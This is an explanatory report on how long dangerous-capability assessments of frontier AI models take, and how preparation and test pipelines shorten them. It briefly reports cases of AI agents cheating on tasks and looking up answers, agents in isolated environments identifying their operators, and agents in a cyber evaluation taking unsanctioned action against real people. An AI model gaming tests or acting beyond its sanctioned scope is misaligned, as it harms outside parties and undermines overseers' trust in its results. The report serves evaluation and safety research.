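# How quickly new AI models and new misuse capabilities can be assessed, and how far preparation helps

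## What does assessing a new AI model involve, and where does the time go?

Assessing an AI model means finding out what it can do, and whether someone could use it to cause serious harm, in time for a decision about its release. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assess their own models. Outside organisations also assess them, including government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and independent groups like METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. The main misuse worries are cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model that can supply a great deal of information about software or virology might help an untrained person complete the steps at which most such attempts fail.

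An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An *assessment* is the whole process from receiving the model to judging its risk, and evaluations are one part of it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes the same distinction. It matters for claims about speed because a test that finishes overnight can be part of an assessment that takes weeks.

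Several developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards against misuse (refusal training, filters and monitoring). An assessment tests whether a new model has reached a threshold, and it often takes several rounds. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before the developer decides on release.

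Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of ability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led the index, and the median one stayed in the lead for about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, so some of these changes were small. Still, at that pace, a two-month assessment of a leading model would usually end after another model had overtaken it.

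A test result that comes after release cannot inform the decision to release, but it can still be useful. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tests on released models as a way to monitor them and to build a baseline for the next ones. A developer can also act on late results by changing or withdrawing a model that it serves from its own computers. But the Frontier Model Forum cautions that learning from a reversible release mainly helps with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm. Even when results come before release, they can arrive only days ahead. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, dates METR's preliminary results on OpenAI's GPT-5 to six days before the model came out.

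### Four kinds of test

**Automated question sets** need the fewest resources. The evaluator gives the model multiple-choice or open-ended questions, and software marks the answers. For open-ended questions, the marker is usually a second language model using a rubric, a list of what a right answer must contain, which specialists wrote beforehand. The evaluator checks this "autograder" against marks from human experts. Such tests can cover many subjects within a few days, though the AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks to include quality checks and reporting. They show what a model knows and how well it can instruct or troubleshoot, but in conditions unlike real use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns that choosing to automate leads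 evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score, which may not be what they wanted to know. It recommends using these tests as a baseline or as a screening tool to check quickly whether deeper testing is needed. Once the leading models all score near the top of a question set, which evaluators call saturation, it no longer separates them.

**Agent tasks** require the model to do a piece of work on an isolated computer. The evaluator puts the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. One attempt at one task is called an agent run. Cyber tests usually use a "capture the flag" format, where the model has to break into a target system and find a hidden string of text, so scoring is automatic. Runs need little human attention, but somebody has to build the target beforehand, and the computing can be expensive. In one 2025 assessment,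 METR allowed 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. Agent tasks provide evidence of whether a model can carry a chain of steps through to the end. However, capture-the-flag exercises cover only some of what a real attack involves, and the AI Security Institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in others.

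In **expert red-teaming**, people who know the field act as adversaries. Some follow a scenario whose steps the evaluator has set, such as the steps of a particular crime. Others get only a goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how much the model will help them achieve it. They may test for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, and they can follow up on an odd answer, which a fixed question set doesn't allow. A full exercise takes up experts' time and can last several weeks. It covers fewer areas than automated tests and usually tries each scenario only once, so it is unclear how much of a result was luck.

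**Uplift trials** compare people who have AI help with people who don't, but who typically have ordinary tools such as internet search. A biological trial might give novices technical tasks related to work on pathogens, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous, and compare the two groups' success rates. These trials are the most direct measure of what a model adds. Once a trial has shown what level of model ability makes a difference to people, evaluators can watch for that level with quicker tests, such as question sets. The trials themselves are slow to design, run and analyse. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that they are feasible for every model and suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk. Even a good trial distorts the real situation, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, materials and perhaps a laboratory, all of which a real attacker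 would have to find.

Evaluators seldom run all four on every model. The AI Security Institute planned to start with quick automated tests and add more human effort when the results were worrying or surprising.

### From risk model to report

METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is a useful example because METR published the dates. It covered the dangers of autonomous AI, not misuse, but a misuse assessment goes through the same stages.

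The work starts with a risk model, a detailed account of how a capability could lead to harm and which steps are hard without AI. METR already had two, one for AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and one for AI that acquires the resources it needs to run and evades shutdown. In biology, if specialists believe that novices fail mostly at laboratory technique, the tests should measure whether the model helps novices complete laboratory protocols. Risk models for misuse often depend on sensitive information about attackers and methods, so part of this stage has to wait for the people who hold it.

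The next step is to prepare the tests. METR reused a suite of 170 tasks, most of them in software, with estimates of how long each takes a skilled person, based mainly on contractors who had done the work. All of this could be prepared before the new model was available. The AI Security Institute prepares further through what it calls preregistration, in which its staff review and approve the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model. They can settle the final prompts and settings only once they have access. The Frontier Model Forum is less sure that it is wise to fix everything early, since flaws in an experiment often become clear only once it is running.

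The evaluator's schedule also depends on the developer. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version counted as final. On 12 November, eight days into the ten between first access and the draft report, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR collected the main results in its report after this notice, and sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November. An evaluator without a finished test suite probably could not have kept to this schedule. Access to the early version was still useful, because METR had used that version's failed runs to look for broken tasks.

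The evaluator also has to fit its own software to each model. OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's scaffold relied on, so every action used more tokens, and METR raised the budget per attempt to compensate. The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. METR tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, and both seemed to do worse than its standard one. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied, among other things, a set-up guide for OpenAI's software, a "railfree" variant of the model and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

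Running the tests is only part of an assessment, though outsiders tend to think it is the whole. It is good practice to start with small trial runs to catch faults before spending the full computing budget. Grading is quick when a program can check the answers, but slower when people must judge them, as METR's staff did with two long programming projects.

Reading the records of the runs takes longer than one might expect and can change the result. METR had another model screen 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and staff read those and confirmed 14. METR's headline figure is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Counting the 14 runs as failures cut this figure from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also found seven defective tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate to nearly three and a half hours. These corrections didn't change METR's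 conclusion, but they would have if it had depended on a three-hour threshold.

The last stages are interpreting the results and writing the report. METR had to decide what its figure implied about the two risks over the following six months, relying partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about training and internal use. It sent the list on 5 November and had the most important answers five days later. OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to review and approve the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

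Sorted by when the work can happen, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Possible before the model exists | Recurs for every model | Waits on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Most of it | A check for new abilities | Subject experts, holders of sensitive information |
| Test building | Tasks, rubrics, human baselines | Replacement of saturated tests | Subject experts, baseline participants |
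| Access | Contracts, secure computers | Connection to each version | Developer |
| Adapting the software | General framework | Fit to the model's interface | Developer's documentation |
| Elicitation | Protocols, standard scaffolds | Prompts, tools, settings | Developer's advice |
| Runs | Rehearsals on older models | All final runs | A stable version from the developer |
| Grading | Autograders, scoring rules | Marks and spot checks | Experts, for open-ended work |
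| Checking transcripts | Automated scanners | Human reading of flagged runs | Seldom anyone |
| Judgement | Thresholds, decision rules | Interpretation | Developer's answers, subject experts |
| Report | Draft text | Results and caveats | Developer's review |

The second column roughly matches an evaluator's standing infrastructure, meaning the test suites, software, secure computers, staff and agreements it can keep ready between models. Many of the delays in METR's two weeks came from items in the last column.

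### When nobody has built the test

Assessment is fastest when evaluators are testing a new model for a known risk. For example, to find out whether the latest model can do more than its predecessor on existing cyber tasks, they can begin at the third row of the table.

For a new misuse capability, the evaluator has to start again from the first row. Before the first meaningful run, someone has to notice that the model might help with a kind of harm that no one had worked through, find specialists, agree on which steps are hard, invent safe stand-in tasks and measure how people do on them. Existing tests can mislead in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum says new abilities such as computer use and extended reasoning may need their own assessment methods, even in a model that looks weaker on the usual benchmarks. It also warns that experts can pick the wrong obstacle to test. A model that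 fails a test of inventing new biological threats may still help an attacker in a way nobody tested.

Existing models can also gain new capabilities. People outside the developer build better scaffolds, discover prompts that work and find ways round safeguards, so an ability that was out of reach at launch may become available months later. By then, assessors already have the access arrangements and software connections for the model, and lack only the test.

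### What preparation can save

A simple formula shows how these stages limit the gain from preparation. Let *p* be the share of the work that preparation speeds up, and *s* the factor by which that share gets faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when extra processors speed up only part of it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessment would take 60 days if the evaluator had nothing ready, and that preparation makes 70 per cent of the work (*p* = 0.7) ten times faster (*s* = 10). That work then takes about 4 days instead of 42. The other 18 days do not change, so the whole assessment takes about 22 days, a speed-up of 2.7. However large *s* becomes, the assessment never takes less than 18 days.

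Beyond a certain point, making tests faster saves little more time. Doing the prepared share of the work 100 times faster, instead of 10 times, saves less than four more days. Raising that share from 70 to 80 per cent, with *s* still at 10, saves more than five days, and an evaluator might achieve this by agreeing the terms of access in advance. For a misuse capability that has no test, *p* may be much smaller. If preparation speeds up only a fifth of the work, the same 60 days fall to 49.

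The stages are only partly sequential, though the formula treats them as fully so. METR ran tests while it waited for OpenAI's answers, and such overlapping days should count once. Late changes add time, because the evaluator has to repeat some stages after a bug notice or a new version of the model. Prepared stages are the quickest to repeat.

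## How long do assessments take, and how long do evaluators get?

Evaluators have published two timetables for real assessments. Both are shorter than the 60 days invented for that example, at least for the tests they expect to run on most models.

### The time evaluators say they need

In 2024, the AI Security Institute set out a timetable with three tiers of testing. It was still piloting the approach, and called the timetable an ideal that it was working towards.

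Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including the report. The Institute accepts low accuracy at this tier and has little confidence that the tests capture the most a model can do. If the results suggest that a model has surpassed the previous best in a worrying area, staff move on to standard testing, which takes one to two weeks. They tailor prompts and tools to the model, develop new attack strategies, examine individual successes and failures, and may bring in some expert red-teamers. Elevated testing is for large jumps in ability or worrying results from standard testing. It includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift trial, and can take several weeks.

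The figure for light testing includes the report, but the figures for standard and elevated testing cover only the tests. If "several weeks" means at least three, a model that went through all three tiers in turn would need a month or more, not counting the time to write up the standard and elevated results. Evaluators could overlap the tiers to save time, but they would then start the expensive work before knowing whether it was necessary.

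The Frontier Model Forum gave its timings in 2025. They describe developers assessing their own models, which is an easier position than an outsider's because nobody has to arrange access. The Forum also distinguishes three kinds of assessment:

- A **relative capability assessment** compares the new model with older ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days. If the new model is clearly weaker than one that the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can often stop there. The same goes for a model that is only slightly better than its predecessor, provided that neither is close to a capability threshold.
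- A **bottleneck assessment** tests for specific abilities that experts think would remove an obstacle to serious harm. For a model near a threshold, it takes between a few days and a couple of weeks from the day the team receives the version to be tested. The team may run automated tests, then manual ones, analyse the results, consult experts and sometimes go back to improve its elicitation. Unexpected findings add to the time.
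- A **threat simulation assessment** works through a large part of an attack from beginning to end, for instance in an uplift trial. The Forum puts no duration on this and doesn't expect developers to do it for every model.

The two timetables broadly agree. Automated tests take days, work that needs human judgement takes a week or two, and trials with people take longer. Neither timetable includes time for building a new test suite, so both depend on a good deal of preparation.

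The Forum also says that some developers avoid delaying a release for this whole period by putting in place safeguards that should be sufficient whatever the assessment finds, then continuing the detailed work during a limited release. It is fairly relaxed about leaving some misuse tests until shortly before release, because people with few resources can usually do serious harm with a model only once it is widely available. It is more cautious about late testing for abilities that would help sophisticated attackers, because they might steal the model during training.

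### The time outside evaluators get

Published figures for access windows, the time outside evaluators have with a model before release, measure different things. Some count the days between first access and release, others the days the developer kept access open, and others the days on which people worked.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed published evaluation reports and concluded that external evaluators still get days with a model rather than weeks. They report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a footnote, they give less than a week for two of the Sonnet 4.5 evaluators, UK AISI and Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception. The two figures may count different things. According to miclchen,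 UK AISI received an early version seven days before the launch, and it presumably could not work right up to the last day.

For some OpenAI models, the developer or the evaluator has published the figures. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers two models released in April 2025, reports that METR's work spanned 15 days. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI switched off its filter for biological content during that time.

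The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes Anthropic's system cards. They cover UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre (since renamed CAISSI). These figures deserve less confidence than the others because miclchen produced the compilation with an AI model, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the original documents.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | What the time measures | Source |
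|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | A week | First access to release | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days | Span of the work | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | External evaluators | A week | Access | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Time to evaluate | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 10 days | First access to draft report | METR |
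| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | A week | Window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Access | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | A week | Window | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Access | SecureBio |

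Most of these periods are about a week, which is enough for the AI Security Institute's light tests and perhaps its quicker standard tests, but not for its elevated testing. All are much shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

Evaluators can have even less time for useful work. METR had ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but only two were left after the bug notice. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 may have included as few as two or three days of red-teaming.

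It also matters when an evaluator's access ends. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), so OpenAI had time to act on what SecureBio found. METR received GPT-4.5 only a week before release, and anything it discovered in the last few days would have been hard to use. Eight days of access ending two weeks before release are probably more useful for a release decision than two weeks ending on launch day.

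Evaluators can sometimes start sooner by testing an unfinished version of a model. METR tested earlier versions of GPT-4.5 and o3, and further training may have changed what the released models could do. Some developers are trying to solve this by testing a version from late in training, then using automated measures to check that later changes stay within set limits. The Forum doesn't consider these techniques reliable yet. Until they are, evaluators may have to accept less testing time if they want to use the final model.

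### The complaints of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They had six months to review GPT-4, and some of its worrying abilities were discovered only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays the report that some testers now had less than a week.

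The sources also complained about the content of the tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse such as the development of biological weapons. These tests can involve assembling a dataset, training the model further on it and bringing in outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing intermediate versions instead of the models it released.

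OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final ones. It said that there was no agreed requirement for further training, and that it followed best practice and disclosed its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework, where the company sets its capability thresholds.

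The testers' account of o3 and the 15 days in OpenAI's system card could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. METR tested earlier versions, while a tester who had to wait for a nearly final version, or whose access started later, could easily have had less than a week.

The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than it looks, though. According to miclchen's compilation, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Few ready-made tests for dangerous abilities existed then, and much of the work was open-ended exploration, which is slow. Short windows also existed before 2025. METR had just six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, according to the same compilation. Still, it took two months to find some of GPT-4's worrying abilities, which is a serious point in the testers' favour. If a similar discovery would take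 two months today, none of the windows in the table would have been long enough.

In July 2026, some testers made similar complaints in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, saying that they now get far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table's latest entry is from April 2026, so its figures neither confirm nor contradict these complaints.

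Testers also told Axios that a developer often gives them a single connection to the model, which they share with other testers and which limits how much they can use it. Such a limit can greatly reduce how much testing fits in a window. At METR's limit of 32 million tokens per attempt, the 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it screened could have used at most about 12 billion tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator may use 2 million tokens a minute. Using 12 billion would then take a little over four days without a pause. If another tester took half the capacity, it would take more than eight days, which is longer than most of the windows in the table. Runs that finish early use fewer tokens, but evaluators also need capacity for trial runs, elicitation and repeats.

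Money is another constraint, and more time with a model doesn't always ease it. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that doing this responsibly would mean competing with governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

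Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says evaluators face short windows, limited access and expensive tests because developers give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This leaves evaluators little power to insist on more time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research would have outsiders test models during training, since a model can do harm inside the company before its release. This would also give evaluators more time, though with an unfinished model.

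### Better preparation or thinner testing?

A shorter window could mean that evaluators have become faster or that they are doing less. To tell which, one has to know whether they still run the same tests to the same depth.

There is good evidence that preparation has made some of the work faster. METR's quick work after the bug notice is one example. METR also reused methods from its assessment of GPT-5 a few months earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) presents two of them, the automated monitor and the list of questions to the developer, as new in the GPT-5 assessment. METR could then apply them to the next model with much less work.

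But in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says the GPT-5 evaluation was more meaningful than earlier ones both because OpenAI had given METR more access and because the science of evaluation had improved. Since both changed at once, we can't tell from the GPT-5 case how much the improved methods would have achieved alone.

The argument that testing has become thinner rests partly on work that evaluators left out. The clearest example, if the Financial Times was right, is that a developer ran the tests with further training only on older models. Automation might explain why a test takes less time, but it doesn't explain that omission. In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long.

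METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had gaps, despite all the preparation. The central measurement was fairly complete, but some of the checks on it were partial. METR could not compare its own scaffold exactly with the alternatives because it could not run them on the same set of tasks. It attributed this to infrastructure problems, not the schedule, and thought a different scaffold was unlikely to change its conclusions. It examined the model's visible reasoning in 81 transcripts, some from an early version, and hoped to cover all its main runs in future.

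Charnock and colleagues would expect something like this. They think evaluators with one to three weeks can use existing tools and public benchmarks to find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate a model's ability, but usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or repeat failed tests. METR's experience suggests that they are too pessimistic about repeats, at least for an evaluator with a finished test suite. They seem right about new methods, which nobody can prepare before knowing what the model requires. They also assume that the number of staff stays the same however long the window is. A larger team could do more in a week, but would still have to wait for long runs and for answers from the developer.

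The AI Security Institute noted in 2024 that evaluators have to decide how much effort to spend on elicitation for each model, and that when time is short this affects how far they can compare models and how sure they can be of a model's limits. Two evaluators might run the same question set in the same number of days and get different scores because one spent longer improving the prompts. Both evaluations would look equally thorough to a reader who saw only the scores and dates.

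It seems most likely that preparation has made repeatable tests fast enough to fit into a week or two, and that evaluators also tend to cut or postpone work they would have to invent for a particular model. Doing so may be acceptable for a familiar risk and a modest improvement. It is much more worrying for a model with a new kind of ability, because the missing work is the most likely to reveal that ability.

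Longer windows have drawbacks too. The developer has to assign staff to supervise the evaluation, and the release may be delayed. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the model may change so much during a long window that the evaluator will have tested something different from what the developer releases. These drawbacks are a reason to save time through preparation where possible, but a week may still be too short.

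The published figures show no steady trend over 2025 and 2026. For Anthropic's models, UK AISI had less than a week, then eight days, then three working days. For OpenAI's, METR had a week with GPT-4.5, worked on o3 for 15 days and took ten days to produce a draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. There are few cases and the time is counted in different ways, so one release that gave evaluators unusually long or short access could change this conclusion.

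The cases are also not a random sample, because miclchen lists only evaluations with a published or estimated duration and notes that many others have none. For example, METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions and information that OpenAI supplied but not how long METR had them. The missing cases could bias the sample in either direction, since a developer may prefer to publish a long access period and an evaluator has more reason to mention a short one. There are also few assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluation reports produced in partnership with developers since March 2023, including six from 2025 and two from 2026 up to late September.

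Even full disclosure of dates would not show whether a shorter assessment was done faster or less thoroughly. Readers would also need to know which version the evaluator tested, how many people worked on the assessment and for how long, how many runs they completed, and which planned tests they dropped. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives dates, versions and an account of the comparisons METR did not finish, but not staff time.

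## What does a standing test pipeline do, and how much time does it save?

A test pipeline is the part of an evaluator's standing infrastructure that connects to a model, has it attempt ready-made tasks on isolated computers, scores the results and logs every run. Without one, an evaluator may need months of engineering before the first serious run, and then weeks to complete the runs. A good pipeline can cut the running time to hours or a few days, though the published evidence for this is mostly evaluators' own estimates.

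### The five layers

UK AISI has published much of its pipeline. It released Inspect, its software for writing and running tests, in the spring of 2024. In June 2026 it added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything needed around such software. The announcement, *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, divides the work into five layers: Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. It says that teams rarely document this work and that each develops much of it from scratch.

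Inspect provides the **Evaluate** layer. An Inspect test has three parts. The *dataset* is a list of tasks, each with its instructions and usually a right answer. The *solver* is the procedure the model follows to attempt a task. It may only send a question and collect the reply, or it may be a full scaffold. The *scorer* marks the result, for instance by checking a capture-the-flag answer or using an autograder.

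None of these parts has to mention a particular model. The evaluator names the model when starting the run, and Inspect translates the requests into the form that the developer's interface expects. The evaluator can therefore run last year's tests on a new model by changing a setting instead of writing a new program. An evaluator who mixed the three parts together, or wrote the model into them, could end up maintaining a hundred programs to run ten tests on ten models.

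In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a single scaffold, written in Inspect, to run six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in fields from software engineering to medicine. The design called for five attempts at each task under each of two conditions, or nearly 24,000 runs in total. They did not tune the scaffold to each benchmark, so they treat their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit from a model.

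Ready-made tests save time only if they work. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires submitters to include a log in which a leading model or a person completes at least one sample of the test. They must also run the test on a leading model, read the logs for technical failures and write checks for any custom tools or scorers. Without these steps, an evaluator may discover a broken task midway through a one-week access window, or may never notice it and conclude that the model is weak.

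The **isolate** layer is needed because an agent under test runs code that nobody has inspected, and in a cyber test the code is meant to attack something. Without this layer, the evaluator has to build disposable computers, control what they can reach, limit their resources and delete them after each run. The protection also has to match the risk. When UK AISI described its toolkit for this in 2025, its main concern was that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, but a growing number of its tests checked whether an agent could escape.

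Isolation that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next, so evaluators can't finish this layer in advance and have to keep working on it. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had identified UK AISI by name and inferred who one of the agent's human operators was, despite countermeasures. Later that year UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it changed its security arrangements.

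**Connect** manages the requests that researchers send to the companies whose models they use. It lets an organisation audit those requests and control the cost. Without it, an evaluator has to write code to connect to each company, keep account keys safe, track spending and handle refused requests.

Adding a new model to a test pipeline sometimes takes more than changing a setting, and many tests break at this step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project to test AI agents in one standard way, lists a dozen such practical hurdles. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many scaffolds used, so scaffold developers had to change their code before testing could start. A widely used connection library recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by their names, and needed an update before it could use GPT-5's reasoning. One hosting company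 put a new version of a model behind the old version's name. METR also ran into trouble when OpenAI's interface lacked an option that METR's scaffold relied on.

**Run** is the platform that provides the machines, data and computing researchers use every day. Without a shared platform, each team must arrange these itself, and specialists who join for an urgent assessment may spend their first days getting permissions and installing software. For misuse tests, the platform must also protect confidential questions and results. In July 2026, UK AISI described how its engineers used leading AI models to look for security mistakes in their own platform.

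**Scale** provides enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download. Evaluators don't have to wait for the developer to grant access to these models after release, but they need very large computers and software to run the models on them. This layer saves little time when the developer serves the model from its own machines.

### What adopters report

Evaluators can use parts of this stack without adopting all of it. Inspect Evals, a companion collection, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. Most come from open benchmarks, so they help with a first comparison between models. Evaluators testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon will probably still need their own confidential tests.

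Apollo Research replaced its internal framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and now builds all its new evaluations on it. Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build, particularly secure environments for agents and tools for looking inside models. METR has built its own open-source platform on Inspect to run larger and more complex evaluations in the cloud. UK AISI says other government institutions also use Inspect and the isolation tools. In July 2026, UK AISI presented the Playbook to fellow institutes at a meeting in Seoul.

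UK AISI chose these examples to promote its own software, so they should be discounted somewhat. Apollo's decision is still fairly strong evidence, because switching takes time for an organisation that already has a working framework. However, Apollo's "months" are an estimate of work avoided before the first assessment, so they don't mean that each later assessment takes months less. The three-month trial also shows that free software takes time to adopt, so an evaluator would be wise to adopt it well before an important model is due.

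### From weeks to hours

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard makes the clearest published claim about running time. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They also compared scaffolds, and completed 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000. Their software starts hundreds of virtual machines, runs each task on its own machine, records the model's requests and shuts the machines down afterwards. A single command can take a test from the first run to an updated leaderboard.

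Kapoor and colleagues say their pipeline cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. They say it did the same for setting up a benchmark, which could previously take a person a week or more. They don't report a timed comparison of the two methods, and their baseline for running time is doing the tasks one after another. Much of the gain would therefore be expected from using hundreds of machines at once. An evaluator who already runs 50 tasks in parallel would gain far less.

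The runs were also short by the standards of dangerous-capability testing. The logs average roughly 115,000 tokens per run (about 2.5 billion in total), far below METR's limit of 32 million per attempt. None of the nine benchmarks tests for cyberattacks or biological misuse. The claim suggests that a pipeline can greatly shorten ordinary agent tests, but it will probably shorten long misuse tests less.

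A fast pipeline can still produce wrong results. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search logs from four of the benchmarks and found that a scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, contained examples from the test. They had to discard the results of these runs, on which they had already spent about $1,000. On another benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the answer online instead of working it out.

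Such errors make models look more capable than they are, but other problems found in the logs could make them look less capable. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks. Not all of these obstacles caused the failure, since agents sometimes succeeded despite them. This kind of error is particularly worrying in a misuse assessment, because a technical fault can look like evidence that a model is harmless.

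The researchers checked samples of the runs the search had flagged and found that between 87 and 100 per cent of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how many problems the search had missed, so although automated log reading saves a great deal of human time, a clean result doesn't prove that the runs were sound.

They also found that a general scaffold usually did worse than one designed for the benchmark. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on one coding test, and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing scientific papers. An evaluator that relies on one general scaffold to save time may underestimate a model, even if the test runs without problems.

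### The least time a set of runs can take

Parallel machines shorten testing only up to a point. Three limits apply at once, and the largest of them gives a lower bound on the running time:

running time ≥ max(longest single run, total agent-hours / parallel slots, total tokens / rate cap)

Agent-hours are the combined length of all the runs. A slot can hold one run at a time, and the rate cap is the most tokens per minute that the developer lets the evaluator use.

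Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 runs, each lasting 2 hours and using 2 million tokens, and can run 100 at once with a total cap of 1 million tokens a minute. One after another, the runs would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. Running 100 at a time, they would take at least 20 hours. But they also use 2 billion tokens in total, so the token cap raises the minimum to about 33 hours.

The token cap limits this evaluator, so buying more machines would not help. At full speed each run uses about 17,000 tokens a minute, so the cap supports only 60 runs at once and the other 40 slots add no speed. To finish sooner, the evaluator would have to use fewer tokens or ask for a higher cap. A cap of about 1.7 million tokens a minute would cut the time to 20 hours. The wait is longer if several testers share one allowance, as they sometimes do.

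The rate cap is likely to matter more as evaluators give models larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that results on several benchmarks, including cyber tasks, kept improving well beyond the usual token limits, and that newer models scored higher with large budgets. UK AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use nearly 18 billion tokens. At 1 million tokens a minute, that would take more than 12 days. With the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI uses to compare models over time, the same number of attempts would take at most 15 hours.

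These are maximum figures, since many attempts succeed early and stop. The low limit also has a legitimate purpose, because an evaluator needs to give old and new models the same budget to measure a trend. But an evaluator who lowers the budget to make a test much faster may miss abilities that a patient, well-funded attacker could bring out.

A better way to save tokens is to stop repeating runs that add little information. In 2026 UK AISI released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This reduces total agent-hours and tokens, so it helps whichever of the two is the main constraint.

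Actual running time will exceed the lower bound because some runs crash, and a long run that starts late can leave the other slots empty while it finishes. Developers may also reject requests when an evaluator reaches the cap. Unless the scaffold retries the request or reports the error, the pipeline may record the rejected request as a wrong answer.

### A prepared test in use: "The Last Ones"

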